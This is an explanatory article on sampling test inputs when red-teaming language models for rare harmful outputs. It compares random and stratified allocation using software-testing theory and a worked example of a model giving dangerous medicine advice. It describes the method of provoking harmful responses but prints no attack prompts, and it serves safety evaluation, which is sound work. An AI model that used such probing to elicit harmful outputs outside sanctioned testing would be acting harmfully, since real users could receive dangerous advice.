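# Stratified or random: how to choose test inputs when red-teaming language models for rare harmful behaviour

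## The choice between random and stratified test inputs

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces its spread from military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, to computer security and then to AI. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes red-teaming as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". To test a language model, a program that answers written prompts with text, red-teamers write prompts that might provoke a harmful response, such as instructions for a weapon or dangerous medical advice.

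Testers often collect such prompts into an evaluation suite, a fixed set that they can run against any model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that the two most cited suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, hold 520 and 400 prompts, and that the largest of the eight suites it audits holds 2,100. A judge then decides whether each response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for telltale phrases, or another language model. A failure is any response, or any action by a model working as an agent, that the judge decides is harmful.

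Evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. At that scale, even rare failures happen often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of more than a billion users running agents at once, where a one-in-a-billion failure probability can still produce many failures. Testers can try only a small fraction of the input space (all the prompts or conversations that the model could be given), so they need a rule for choosing which inputs to try. Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, and most of the theory comes from them.

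### Random testing, stratified testing and allocation

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant and has a log of one million prompts, about a day's traffic. It can test the next version of its model on only 10,000 of them. The company is worried that the model will recommend a dangerous combination of medicines.

Random testing means drawing every test input independently from one distribution over the whole input space. Here the company would draw 10,000 prompts from the log, with every prompt equally likely at each draw, and would not control the mixture of prompts it got.

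For stratified testing, the company first sorts the log into groups that do not overlap, called strata. It fixes in advance how many tests each stratum gets and draws at random only within the stratum. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), whose *Proportional sampling strategy* pulls together much of the software research, use the older names: "subdomain" for a stratum and "partition testing" for the method. The rule that sets the number of tests per stratum is the allocation. Two common allocations look like this for the company's log:

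| Stratum | Prompts in the log | Random testing (average) | Proportional allocation | Equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 400,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Programming | 300,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| General knowledge | 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Everyday health | 90,000 | 900 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Combining medicines | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the tests equal to its share of the input distribution. Its column matches the random one, but the random numbers are averages, and in a given run the medicines stratum might get 85 tests or 115. Proportional allocation removes only this variation, and it is provably never worse than random testing at catching a failure.

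Equal quotas give every stratum the same number of tests, whatever its size. Many published prompt sets work this way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a jailbreak study that used 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. The largest suite in Kaur's audit, a multiple-choice test called SafetyBench, has 2,100 questions, 300 in each of seven categories. Mixed allocation combines rules by distributing part of the test budget proportionally and giving the rest to strata where the tester suspects problems or wants more coverage. The company might spread 5,000 tests in proportion to the log and put the other 5,000 into the two health strata.

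The company does not know that 1 test in 100 fails in the medicines stratum and that none fail in the other four. The failure rate is the probability that one input, drawn from a stated distribution, produces a failure. It is usually written θ for the whole input space and θ_i for stratum i. The medicines stratum holds 1% of the prompts and has θ_i = 0.01, so overall θ = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. On a day with one million prompts, about 100 users would get the dangerous advice.

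### Finding a failure and measuring how often failures occur

How the company should use its 10,000 tests depends on their purpose. One clear example of the dangerous advice is very useful to engineers who are waiting to fix the model, and it hardly matters how the tester found it. But an executive deciding whether to release the model needs an estimate of how often users will encounter that advice.

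Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, treated the distinction between finding failures and measuring everyday performance as central to judging a testing method. Strange inputs that are likely to cause trouble are useful for finding failures, but they are a poor guide to how a program performs in daily use. Inputs that resemble daily use may seldom cause failures. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, called the search for failures "debug testing" and contrasted it with "operational testing", which draws inputs as real users would supply them. The frequencies with which inputs occur in real use are called the deployment distribution or, in the software literature, the "operational profile".

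AI red-teaming has the same split. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much of it serves as an "existence proof". It finds examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of, without trying to count how often they occur. Yet red-teamers increasingly report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge scored as successful, and readers take it as a measure of the model's safety.

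The two aims conflict when the company samples its log with equal quotas. The medicines stratum gets 2,000 of the 10,000 tests, and about 20 of those fail, which gives the engineers plenty to work with. But the raw failure rate across all the tests is then 0.2%, twenty times the true rate. Correcting for this requires weighting the results by the size of each stratum, which a reader who sees only the headline rate cannot do.

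In "Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence", Hamlet and Taylor were mostly critical of partition testing, but they made an exception for catastrophic failures. These may be so rare that they first appear in use, when it is too late, and Hamlet and Taylor thought the only way to look for them was to design a partition for that purpose.

### How many random tests a rare failure takes

For the hunt, the natural yardstick is the detection probability, the chance that a set of tests shows at least one failure. (Software researchers call it the "P-measure".) For random testing the formula takes two steps. A single test passes with probability 1 − θ. The draws are independent, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − θ)^n, and in every other case the tester sees at least one failure:

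detection probability = 1 − (1 − θ)^n

In the company's case θ = 0.0001 and n = 10,000. The chance that every test passes is 0.9999^10,000 = 0.368, so random testing finds the failure with probability 0.632.

The expected number of failures observed (the "E-measure") is still nθ = 1, even though many runs have none, because other runs have two or three. When nθ is far below 1, runs rarely have more than one failure, so the E-measure nearly equals the detection probability. For example, a random sample the size of AdvBench would yield 0.052 failures on average at this rate, with a detection probability of 0.051.

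To find the budget for a 95% chance of at least one failure, set (1 − θ)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ) ≈ 3/θ

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact number is 29,956 tests, which Kaur also gives. The company has a third that many. A sample of 2,100 tests, the size of the biggest suite in Kaur's audit, would miss the failure 81% of the time.

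If n random tests produce no failures, the same arithmetic gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the company's 10,000 tests all pass, it can conclude with that confidence that fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000 lead to dangerous advice, which still allows for up to about 300 cases a day.

All of this assumes that responses to different prompts are independent, which is often untrue of real prompt sets. Prompt writers tend to paraphrase a modest number of templates many times each, and a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates the resulting loss of information with a standard correction from survey statistics. If each template has 25 paraphrases and the correlation between responses to them is only 0.1, the suite provides about as much information as an independent sample 29%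 of its size.

### How a language model differs from the programs in the theory

The classical theory assumes that a program has d possible inputs, each of which either causes a failure or does not. If m of them cause a failure, θ is m/d. Hamlet and Taylor's example is a program that reads three whole numbers and names the type of triangle they form.

Chen and colleagues preferred to draw test inputs uniformly, partly because the deployment distribution of a new product is often unknown and tends to shift once people use it. The same difficulties apply to language models, but uniform sampling is hardly practical for them. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list its inputs, and strings of characters picked uniformly at random would be almost all gibberish. Testers therefore have to choose a distribution before they can sample at random.

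Outputs also vary by chance, because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random. The same prompt can produce a failure on one run and a harmless answer on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with safety training on 313 plainly harmful requests with no trick wording. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered each request once and always chose the likeliest next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it chose words with its usual randomness and the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

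Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing a failure, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. The failure rate θ is the average of these probabilities over the input distribution. The detection formula still holds as long as every test draws a fresh prompt and takes one response, because each test then fails with probability θ. It does not apply to a hundred responses to the same prompt, which give little information about the other prompts.

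For the same reason, a stratum has a failure rate rather than a label of "safe" or "unsafe". Partition testing is appealing largely because testers hope for homogeneous subdomains, Hamlet and Taylor's term for groups in which either every input fails or none does, so that one test per group is enough. Full homogeneity was already rare in ordinary software, and with a language model even a stratum containing a single prompt can lack it, because the prompt may fail on only some tries. In the company's log, a rate of 1 in 100 might mean that 100 of the 10,000 medicines prompts fail every time, or that all 10,000 fail once in a hundred tries. The detection probability is the same in both cases if testers draw prompts at random and sample one response to each, but an engineer looking for the cause would want to know which case applies.

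Then there is the judge. A conventional test often has a known right answer, while deciding whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous takes judgement, and judges get it wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true rate and the rate that a tester can expect to observe:

observed rate = (share of failures caught) × θ + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − θ)

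When failures are rare, the second term is much larger than the first. A judge that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones over the company's 10,000 random tests. The observed failure rate will be about 1%, a hundred times too high. Somebody looking for an example to fix can reread a hundred flagged responses in an afternoon, so the false alarms do them limited harm. Missed failures are a bigger problem for them, because they lower the rate at which tests reveal a real failure to 0.00009 and raise the chance of finding none from 0.368 to 0.407.

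### Myers against Thayer

Chen and colleagues trace software testers' dispute over random inputs to two classic books from the late 1970s. In 1978 Thayer and colleagues, writing on software reliability, recommended random testing for the final testing of a program. A year later Glenford Myers, in *The Art of Software Testing*, called it "probably the poorest" method of designing test cases. The third edition of Myers's book, in a chapter available online as O'Reilly's *Test-Case Design*, still ranks random-input testing as the least effective method. The reason given is that a random selection of inputs is unlikely to be close to the selection that would detect the most errors.

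The two books disagree partly because their aims differ. Myers defined testing as running a program with the intent of finding errors, and by that standard random testing seems wasteful because it ignores everything the tester knows about the program. By final testing, most of the known bugs are gone and people want to know how reliable the program is, which random inputs can help to estimate and hand-picked ones generally cannot. But Myers also claimed that random inputs are bad at finding faults, and in 1984 Duran and Ntafos, prompted by the contradiction between the two books, tested that claim by simulation.

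## Proportional allocation: never worse than random, and seldom much better

To compare the two methods, Duran and Ntafos needed a counterpart to random testing's detection probability, 1 − (1 − θ)^n. In stratum i, all n_i tests pass with probability (1 − θ_i)^(n_i). The tester sees no failure only if the tests pass in every stratum. Draws in different strata are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

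stratified detection probability = 1 − ∏(1 − θ_i)^(n_i)

The sign ∏ denotes the product over all strata. In the company's log, failures occur only in the medicines stratum, so the other four factors equal 1. Proportional allocation puts 100 tests into that stratum, and they all pass with probability 0.99^100 = 0.366. With random testing, the probability of finding no failures was 0.368. Sorting its million prompts into five strata therefore raises the company's chance of finding the dangerous advice from 63.2% to 63.4%.

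### The simulations

*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) compared the two methods on hypothetical programs, each with 25 or 50 strata whose sizes and failure rates were drawn at random. Each stratum had a 2% chance of failing almost always (θ_i above 0.98) and a 98% chance of failing seldom (θ_i below 0.049), which imitated the nearly homogeneous groups that testers hope for. The stratified tester ran one test in each stratum, and the random tester ran the same total number. Although this setup seemed to favour stratifying, the two methods performed almost equally well. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing might often be more cost-effective, since the tester doesn't have to divide up the inputs.

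One test per stratum is an equal quota rather than a proportional one. This did little harm here because the simulation drew stratum sizes and failure rates independently, so large strata were no more prone to failure than small ones.

Hamlet and Taylor found the result so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulation. With 25 strata and the settings above, stratified testing found a failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. A random tester would have needed 32 tests to match the 25 stratified ones. Hamlet and Taylor then varied the share of strata with high failure rates from 1% to 30%, made the strata more and less homogeneous, and tried other numbers of strata and of tests per stratum. The results kept favouring stratified testing, but not by much. They put random testing at 80% or more of its effectiveness in every case. (The widest gap among these variations,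 0.49 against 0.34, works out at 69%. They list it as 0.85, presumably because they averaged the ratio over individual trials.)

The second decimals in these figures are unreliable. Hamlet and Taylor ran practically the same settings twice more and got 0.66 against 0.60 and then 0.68 against 0.58. For the stratified tester, the exact average is 1 − (1 − 0.0438)^25 = 0.67, because the strata's failure rates are independent and average 0.0438. So the 0.75 probably came from a lucky batch of trials. The gap between the methods, somewhere between six and ten percentage points, appeared each time.

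A more serious problem is that the average simulated program failed on about 4% of its inputs, which Hamlet and Taylor considered much too high for released software. A hundred random tests would find a failure in such a program 98% of the time, so a more elaborate method would be unnecessary. The effect of much lower failure rates is easier to see from the algebra.

### Why proportional allocation never loses

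Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, were the first to compare stratified and random testing analytically. They proved that stratified testing is at least as likely to find a failure if all strata have the same size and get the same number of tests. Real strata rarely have the same size, but Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, showed that the result also holds for strata of different sizes if the number of tests in each is proportional to its size.

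The proof is short. Write p_i for the share of the input distribution that falls in stratum i. The overall failure rate is then θ = Σ p_i θ_i, and proportional allocation sets n_i = n p_i. Taking logarithms of the two miss probabilities (the chances that every test passes) gives:

random: n ln(1 − θ) = n ln(Σ p_i (1 − θ_i))

proportional: n Σ p_i ln(1 − θ_i)

Both expressions average the same passing probabilities, 1 − θ_i, with the same weights. The expression for random testing uses the logarithm of the average, while the one for proportional allocation uses the average of the logarithms. The logarithm is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies below the curve, so the average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Proportional allocation therefore never has a higher miss probability than random testing.

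Proportional allocation and random sampling perform equally well only if every stratum has the same failure rate. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2015) say in *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* that equal rates are very unlikely in practice, so proportional allocation should nearly always be strictly better.

Suppose half of all inputs fail 20% of the time and the other half never fail. Two random tests both pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one test in each half gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. The expected number of failures is 0.2 either way, and in general proportional allocation leaves it at nθ. But the random tester sees two failures in 1% of runs, when one is enough, whereas the stratified tester never sees two, so the same average number of failures is spread over more runs.

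The software papers usually assume that every input is equally likely, but the proof doesn't need this because it uses only the shares p_i and the failure rates. It also holds for prompts drawn from a deployment distribution and for a model whose answers vary randomly, as long as each test uses a fresh prompt and the draws within a stratum keep the relative frequencies of the whole distribution. *PSALM* (2025) extends the guarantee to metamorphic testing, in which testers who don't know the right answer check whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent. Its experiments covered eight programs and 184 deliberately altered versions of them.

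Chen and Yu (2000), in *The universal safeness of test allocation strategies for partition testing*, proved the converse: only proportional allocation is "universally safe", meaning at least as good as random testing for every program, wherever the failures lie. Any other way of dividing the same n tests gives some stratum less than its proportional share. If all the failures lie in that stratum, the expected number of failures found drops below nθ, and at low failure rates the detection probability drops with it.

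Equal quotas, for instance, would give the company's writing and editing stratum 2,000 tests instead of 4,000. If the 100 bad answers a day all came from that stratum, one in 4,000 of its prompts would produce a bad answer, and the company would miss the failure with probability 0.61 instead of 0.37. Unequal allocation can improve on random sampling far more than proportional allocation does if it puts more tests where the failures are. Without information about the failures, though, any unequal allocation could do worse than proportional allocation.

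### How much it gains

For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x − x²/2. Put this into the two logarithms above and the first-order terms cancel, because both add up to −nθ. The second-order terms leave:

ln(miss probability, proportional) ≈ ln(miss probability, random) − (n/2) × V

where V = Σ p_i θ_i² − θ² is the variance of the failure rate between strata, weighted by their shares. For the company, V = 0.01 × 0.01² − 0.0001² = 0.00000099. Multiplied by n/2 = 5,000, this comes to 0.005, so the miss probability falls by half of one per cent of itself, from 0.368 to 0.366.

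The gain is small because V contains squares of failure rates. V can't exceed θ times the failure rate of the worst stratum, so the logarithm of the miss probability falls by at most about nθ/2 times that rate. At nθ = 1, where the search could easily succeed or fail, a worst stratum with a 1% failure rate lowers the miss probability by at most about 0.5%. To cut the miss probability by a tenth, the tester needs a stratum where the model fails on about one prompt in five.

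Nair and colleagues suggested expressing the gain as an equivalent failure rate, ρ, and Chen and colleagues do the same. A stratified set of n tests has the same detection probability as n random tests of a program whose failure rate is ρ. Under proportional allocation, ρ is never below θ. For the company, ρ is 0.0001005 and θ is 0.0001, so adding 50 random tests to the original 10,000 would give the same gain. The rule of three also still applies. If 10,000 proportional tests all pass, the company can be 95% confident that ρ is below 3 in 10,000, and therefore that θ is too.

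Hamlet and Taylor worked out the most favourable case for stratifying, with strata of equal size, one test in each and all the failures in a single stratum. Each entry below is random testing's detection probability divided by stratified testing's. A dash marks an impossible combination, where the stratum containing the failures would need a failure rate above 1.

| Number of strata | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.0001 | θ = 0.00001 |
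|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | – | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | – | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Using 50 strata helps noticeably when the failure rate θ is 1 in 100, but hardly at all when it is 1 in 1,000. The advantage becomes worthwhile only when the number of strata is of the same order as 1/θ, and even then it is limited. With K strata and θ = 1/K, every input in the bad stratum fails. The stratified tester is certain to find a failure, while the random tester finds one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as K grows.

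However the strata are drawn, proportional allocation's detection probability can't exceed 1 or the expected number of failures, nθ. Random testing's detection probability is at least 1 − e^(−nθ). The ratio of this lower bound to the upper bound, min(1, nθ), is smallest at nθ = 1, where it is 1 − 1/e. Random testing therefore has at least 63% of the detection probability of proportional allocation.

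### One test in each of n strata

Weyuker and Jeng noticed that when a stratum has several tests, splitting it into equal parts and sharing the tests out among them never lowers the detection probability. Repeating this until every stratum holds one test leaves n strata of equal size. The software literature calls this "optimally refined proportional sampling". Chan, Mak and colleagues (1999) tried it on published programs in which they had planted errors, in *On the effectiveness of the optimally refined proportional sampling testing strategy*. According to Chen and colleagues, the detection probability averaged about 7.5% higher than for random testing. The largest improvement was 27%, and the smallest was statistically insignificant.

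These gains are much larger than the company's because very small strata can be almost full of failing inputs. In programs that process numbers, the inputs that trigger an error often lie side by side. (Adaptive random testing uses the same fact, by choosing each new test far from the earlier ones.) The company could imitate the method by cutting its log into 10,000 blocks of 100 prompts and drawing one prompt from each. Suppose the dangerous advice comes from 100 prompts that fail every time. Then everything depends on how those prompts fall among the blocks:

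| Where the 100 failing prompts lie | Miss probability |
|---|---|
| One in each of 100 blocks | 0.366 |
| Five in each of 20 blocks | 0.358 |
| 25 in each of four blocks | 0.316 |
| 50 in each of two blocks | 0.250 |
| All in one block | 0 |

If the failing prompts are scattered, 10,000 strata are no better than the original five. The last row is the ideal case in Hamlet and Taylor's table, and reaching it would require sorting the prompts so that nearly all the dangerous ones are next to each other before anyone has seen them fail.

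Simply avoiding repeated prompts can help as much as proportional allocation does. The formulas so far assume that testers draw with replacement, so the same prompt may come up twice. Among 10,000 random draws from a million prompts, about 50 are repeats. Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000) proved in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* that drawing without replacement is at least as good, even after allowing for the larger number of distinct tests. If the 100 failing prompts fail every time, a random tester who never repeats a prompt has a miss probability of 0.366, the same as with the five strata. Combining the two measures lowers it to 0.364. Avoiding repeats matters even less when prompts fail only occasionally.

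### Fractions of a test

A proportional share is often not a whole number. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, give the example of two strata with 64 and 36 inputs and a budget of ten tests. The exact shares are 6.4 and 3.6, so the tester has to round to either 6 and 4 or 7 and 3.

Proportional allocation can do worse than random testing when the number of tests in each stratum has to be rounded. Suppose exactly one of the 100 inputs fails. Ten random tests find it with probability 0.096. With a rounded split of 6 and 4, the probability is 0.107 if the failing input is in the smaller stratum, but 0.090 if it is in the larger one. Chen and colleagues show that, unless all strata fail equally often, some allocation close to the exact shares always beats random testing, but the tester would need to know where the failures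 are to identify it.

The risk is still small. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation in which six methods of approximating the exact shares each produced 40,000 allocations. Averaged over 100 arrangements of the failures, about 99% of the allocations had a higher detection probability than random testing.

For choosing among the roundings they recommend the Basic Maximin Algorithm, which makes the worst case as good as possible. It has two steps:

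1. Give every stratum one test.
2. Give the next test to the stratum with the lowest sampling rate, n_i divided by the stratum's size, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose the company can afford only 20 tests. The first step gives one to each of the five strata. Writing and editing then has the lowest sampling rate, one test per 400,000 prompts, so it gets the sixth test. Programming, with one per 300,000, gets the seventh. Writing and editing and general knowledge then both have one per 200,000, so they get the next two tests, in either order. Everyday health doesn't get its second test until the fifteenth is assigned, and the medicines stratum never gets a second.

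| Stratum | Exact share of 20 tests | Basic Maximin Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 8 | 7 |
| Programming | 6 | 6 |
| General knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Everyday health | 1.8 | 2 |
| Combining medicines | 0.2 | 1 |

The rule works because each failing input adds its stratum's sampling rate to the number of failures the tester expects to find. In the worst case, all the failing inputs lie in the stratum with the lowest rate, so the tester does best by making the lowest rate as high as possible. In the example, writing and editing has the lowest rate. If all the failing inputs are there, the company expects to find an eighth fewer than a random tester would, and if they are all in the medicines stratum, it expects to find five times as many.

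Chen and Yu proved that the algorithm is optimal in this sense when there are few enough failing inputs to fit into the smallest stratum. The proof concerns expected failures. There is no exact solution for the detection probability, though the two measures nearly coincide at low failure rates. The algorithm produces exact proportional shares when they are possible. The allocation is also optimal after every test from the first full round on, so a tester can stop early or continue past the planned budget. Preparing for the worst case is cautious, and Chen and Yu (2002), in *A decision-theoretic approach to the test allocation problem in partition testing*, treat it as one of several reasonable criteria for deciding under uncertainty.

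The first step fails if there are more strata than tests. The company can then merge some strata, or it can go back to equal blocks, which keep the full guarantee. With 20 tests, it sorts its log by stratum, cuts it into 20 blocks of 50,000 prompts and draws one prompt from each. The blocks are strata of equal size with one test each, so Weyuker and Jeng's theorem applies and the company can't do worse than random testing. But the last block contains 40,000 prompts about everyday health and all 10,000 about combining medicines, so the medicines stratum gets a test in only one run out of five.

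Proportional allocation requires the tester to know how large the strata are. Leung and colleagues point out that relative sizes are enough, and that these can be estimated from a random sample. A company that doesn't want to sort a million prompts could sort a few thousand chosen at random and use those proportions, although errors in them weaken the guarantee just as rounding does.

### Ntafos's objections

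In *On Random and Partition Testing*, Ntafos (1998) criticised proportional allocation as infeasible and unrealistic. He read Chen and colleagues as recommending it as the best way to stratify, but they replied that they had only shown it to be safe. A tester who knows something about the failures may do better with another allocation, and proportional allocation doesn't suit a tester who will accept more risk for better results. Ntafos also objected that exact proportions can require an enormous number of tests. Chen and colleagues answered that nobody had proposed adding tests to make the proportions exact, and that an approximation would do.

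His more interesting objection was that proportional allocation makes stratified testing, the stronger method, behave like random testing. He argued that it only removes chance variation in the share of tests each stratum receives, and that the two methods become the same as the number of tests grows. Chen and colleagues disputed that stratified testing is the stronger method, because a bad allocation makes it worse than random testing. They also named two differences between the methods that they considered fundamental.

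One argument for stratifying is that it puts at least one test into every stratum, while random testing may miss a small one. A stratum holding 100 of the company's million prompts would get no test in 37% of random runs. The other argument is that, with at least one test in every stratum, the detection probability is at least the failure rate of the worst stratum. A tester who isolates a group of inputs that nearly always fail is therefore nearly certain to find the failure. Both arguments are correct, but they matter most when a stratum is both tiny and full of failures. For the company's five strata, the second guarantees only a 1% chance of detection.

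In Ntafos's simulations, proportional and random testing differed little in most cases. Raising the number of proportional tests from 100 to 4,000 improved the detection probability only from 93% to 99.95%, and his last objection was that this gain did not justify the extra 3,900 tests. Chen and colleagues replied that no method can do much better than one that already succeeds more than nine times in ten, and that in a safety-critical system the difference between 93% and 99.95% may be a matter of life and death.

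Given this reply, the simulations no longer count as evidence, because they mostly covered failures that are easy to find. But the reply doesn't justify proportional allocation for rare failures. There is plenty of room for improvement in those cases, and the variance formula shows that proportional allocation usually fails to provide it. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) revisits the subject, starting from the early finding that partition testing was not significantly more effective than random testing.

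In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), Nair and colleagues argued that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong, and they demonstrated its usefulness with a real application. They were defending partition testing in general, which includes allocations that give more tests to suspect strata.

Ntafos was largely right that proportional allocation seldom does much better than random testing, and Chen and colleagues were right that it never does worse. If the company's log already has topic labels, proportional allocation improves detection with no extra work. If staff would have to label the prompts first, the company can get the same detection probability by running 50 more random tests instead.

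## Oversampling suspected strata: what it gains and how it backfires

The company suspects its medicines prompts, but under proportional allocation, they get only one test in a hundred. It could test them more by running fewer tests in the strata it trusts. Depending on where the failures are, this can raise the chance of finding the dangerous advice from 63% to over 99%, or lower it to 8%.

### The condition for a gain

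Write q_i for stratum i's share of the tests, alongside p_i for its share of the inputs. A stratified tester then expects n Σ q_i θ_i failures and a random tester expects n Σ p_i θ_i. Unequal allocation finds more failures on average if

Σ q_i θ_i > Σ p_i θ_i

In words, the strata that get extra tests must fail more often than average. The exact version uses the oversampling ratio w_i = q_i / p_i, which is 1 for a stratum with its proportional share of tests and 5 for a stratum with five times that many. Subtracting the right side from the left gives

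Σ q_i θ_i − Σ p_i θ_i = Σ p_i w_i θ_i − θ = Cov(w, θ)

This is the covariance between the oversampling ratio and the failure rate, with each stratum weighted by its size. (The weighted average of the ratios is 1 because the q_i add up to 1.) Stratifying finds more failures than random testing if the covariance is positive, and fewer if it is negative. If every stratum fails equally often, the covariance is zero and even very uneven quotas don't change the expected number of failures.

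With equal quotas, the left side of the inequality is the plain average of the strata's failure rates, and the right side is their average weighted by stratum size. Equal quotas therefore do better than random sampling when small strata tend to have higher failure rates than large ones.

The condition is about expected failures, but at low failure rates it also nearly determines the detection probability. The probability of finding no failures is at most e^(−n Σ q_i θ_i) with stratified sampling and very close to e^(−nθ) with random sampling. So an allocation that clearly raises the expected number of failures also makes finding none less likely.

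If the company knew the failure rate in every stratum, it would find the most failures by putting every test into the worst one. Running all 10,000 tests on medicines prompts would produce about 100 failures. But a company that already knew these rates would have little need to test, and if it was wrong about which stratum was worst, it could find none.

### One set of quotas, two places for the harm

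Suppose the company redraws its strata around the topics that worry it. It merges writing and editing with general knowledge into one stratum of 600,000 prompts, since both look harmless. It keeps the 10,000 medicines prompts as one stratum and splits programming and everyday health into 18 narrower ones, such as malware and dieting. With equal quotas, each of the 20 strata gets 500 tests.

The medicines stratum now gets 500 tests instead of about 100. If the failure rate there is 1 in 100, the company expects five failures instead of the one expected from random testing, and the probability of missing the problem falls from 0.368 to 0.99^500 = 0.007. Random testing would need about 50,000 tests to do as well.

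Suppose the company has guessed wrong. The model handles direct questions about medicines correctly, but when people ask it to shorten a relative's medication notes, it sometimes drops a warning and recommends the dangerous combination. The company filed those prompts under writing and editing. There are still 100 bad answers a day, so θ is still 1 in 10,000, but they come from the merged stratum, where one prompt in 6,000 gets a bad answer. Equal quotas put only 500 tests there, compared with about 6,000 under random testing, so they miss the failure with probability (1 − 1/6,000)^500 = 0.92.

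Random testing misses the failure with probability 0.368 in both cases, because its chance of a miss depends only on the overall failure rate. In the second case, it is about eight times as likely as the quotas to find the failure. Weyuker and Jeng had warned of this. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of their analysis, a poor partition produces strata with low failure rates, and if the tester samples these too rarely, stratified testing can be many times weaker than random testing.

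Under equal quotas with K strata, a stratum gets more than its proportional share of tests only if it holds less than 1/K of the inputs, here 5%. The merged stratum loses the most tests because it is the largest. Testers tend to split the topics that worry them into small strata and leave the rest together, as happened here, so equal quotas take the most tests away from areas that nobody has thought about much.

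If the harm must be in one of these two places, equal quotas have a lower average miss probability than random testing only when the company is more than about 60% confident that the harm is in the medicines stratum.

### Keeping part of the budget proportional

A mixed allocation lowers the stakes. The company can distribute 5,000 tests in proportion to the log and the other 5,000 in equal quotas of 250. The medicines stratum then gets 50 + 250 = 300 tests, and the merged stratum gets 3,000 + 250 = 3,250. The miss probability is 0.05 if the harm is in medicines and 0.58 if it is in the merged stratum. Other splits of the budget give these results:

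| Share of tests kept proportional | Miss probability, harm in medicines | Miss probability, harm in merged stratum | Highest miss probability the proportional part allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal quotas) | 0.007 | 0.920 | 1 |
| A quarter | 0.018 | 0.732 | 0.779 |
| Half | 0.049 | 0.582 | 0.607 |
| Three quarters | 0.134 | 0.463 | 0.472 |
| All | 0.366 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The last column holds wherever the failures are. Proportional allocation is never worse than random testing with the same number of tests, so the 5,000 proportional tests miss the failure with probability at most 0.9999^5,000 = 0.607. The other 5,000 tests can only add to what these find. If a tester keeps a share λ of the budget proportional, every stratum gets at least λ times its proportional number of tests, which gives two guarantees:

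expected failures ≥ λnθ

miss probability ≤ (random testing's miss probability)^λ

At worst, then, a half-and-half split does as well as random testing with half the budget, so the company would need to double its tests to make up for a completely mistaken suspicion. Under pure equal quotas it would need twelve times the original number, because the merged stratum gets only a twelfth of its proportional share.

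The best split depends on how much the company trusts its suspicion. If it thinks the failure is equally likely to be in either place, the average miss probability is 0.46 with equal quotas, 0.32 with half the budget allocated proportionally and 0.30 with three quarters. If it is 90% sure that the failure is in the medicines stratum, allocating a quarter proportionally is best, at 0.09. Equal quotas alone do slightly worse, at 0.10, because they would very likely miss a failure in the other place, and even a small chance of that outweighs the benefit of extra tests on medicines.

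### Hamlet and Taylor's hidden classes

Hamlet and Taylor noted that the earlier simulations ignored one reason for stratifying. A real tester may draw up classes (their word for strata) to concentrate tests where failures are likely. So they devised "special-purpose models."

In one series of runs they made classes with high failure rates progressively less likely to receive a random input, keeping Duran and Ntafos's other settings, including one test per class. Random testing's detection probability fell from 0.58 to 0.47. The stratified figure moved between 0.64 and 0.71 with no clear trend. That variation must be chance, because stratified testing ran one test in every class regardless of how likely a random input was to fall there.

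The gap was wider than before but still modest, because even the "good" classes had an average background failure rate of about 2.5%. Even if random testing never reached a bad class, 25 tests would find a failure with probability 1 − 0.9755^25 = 0.46, almost exactly the lowest figure Hamlet and Taylor observed.

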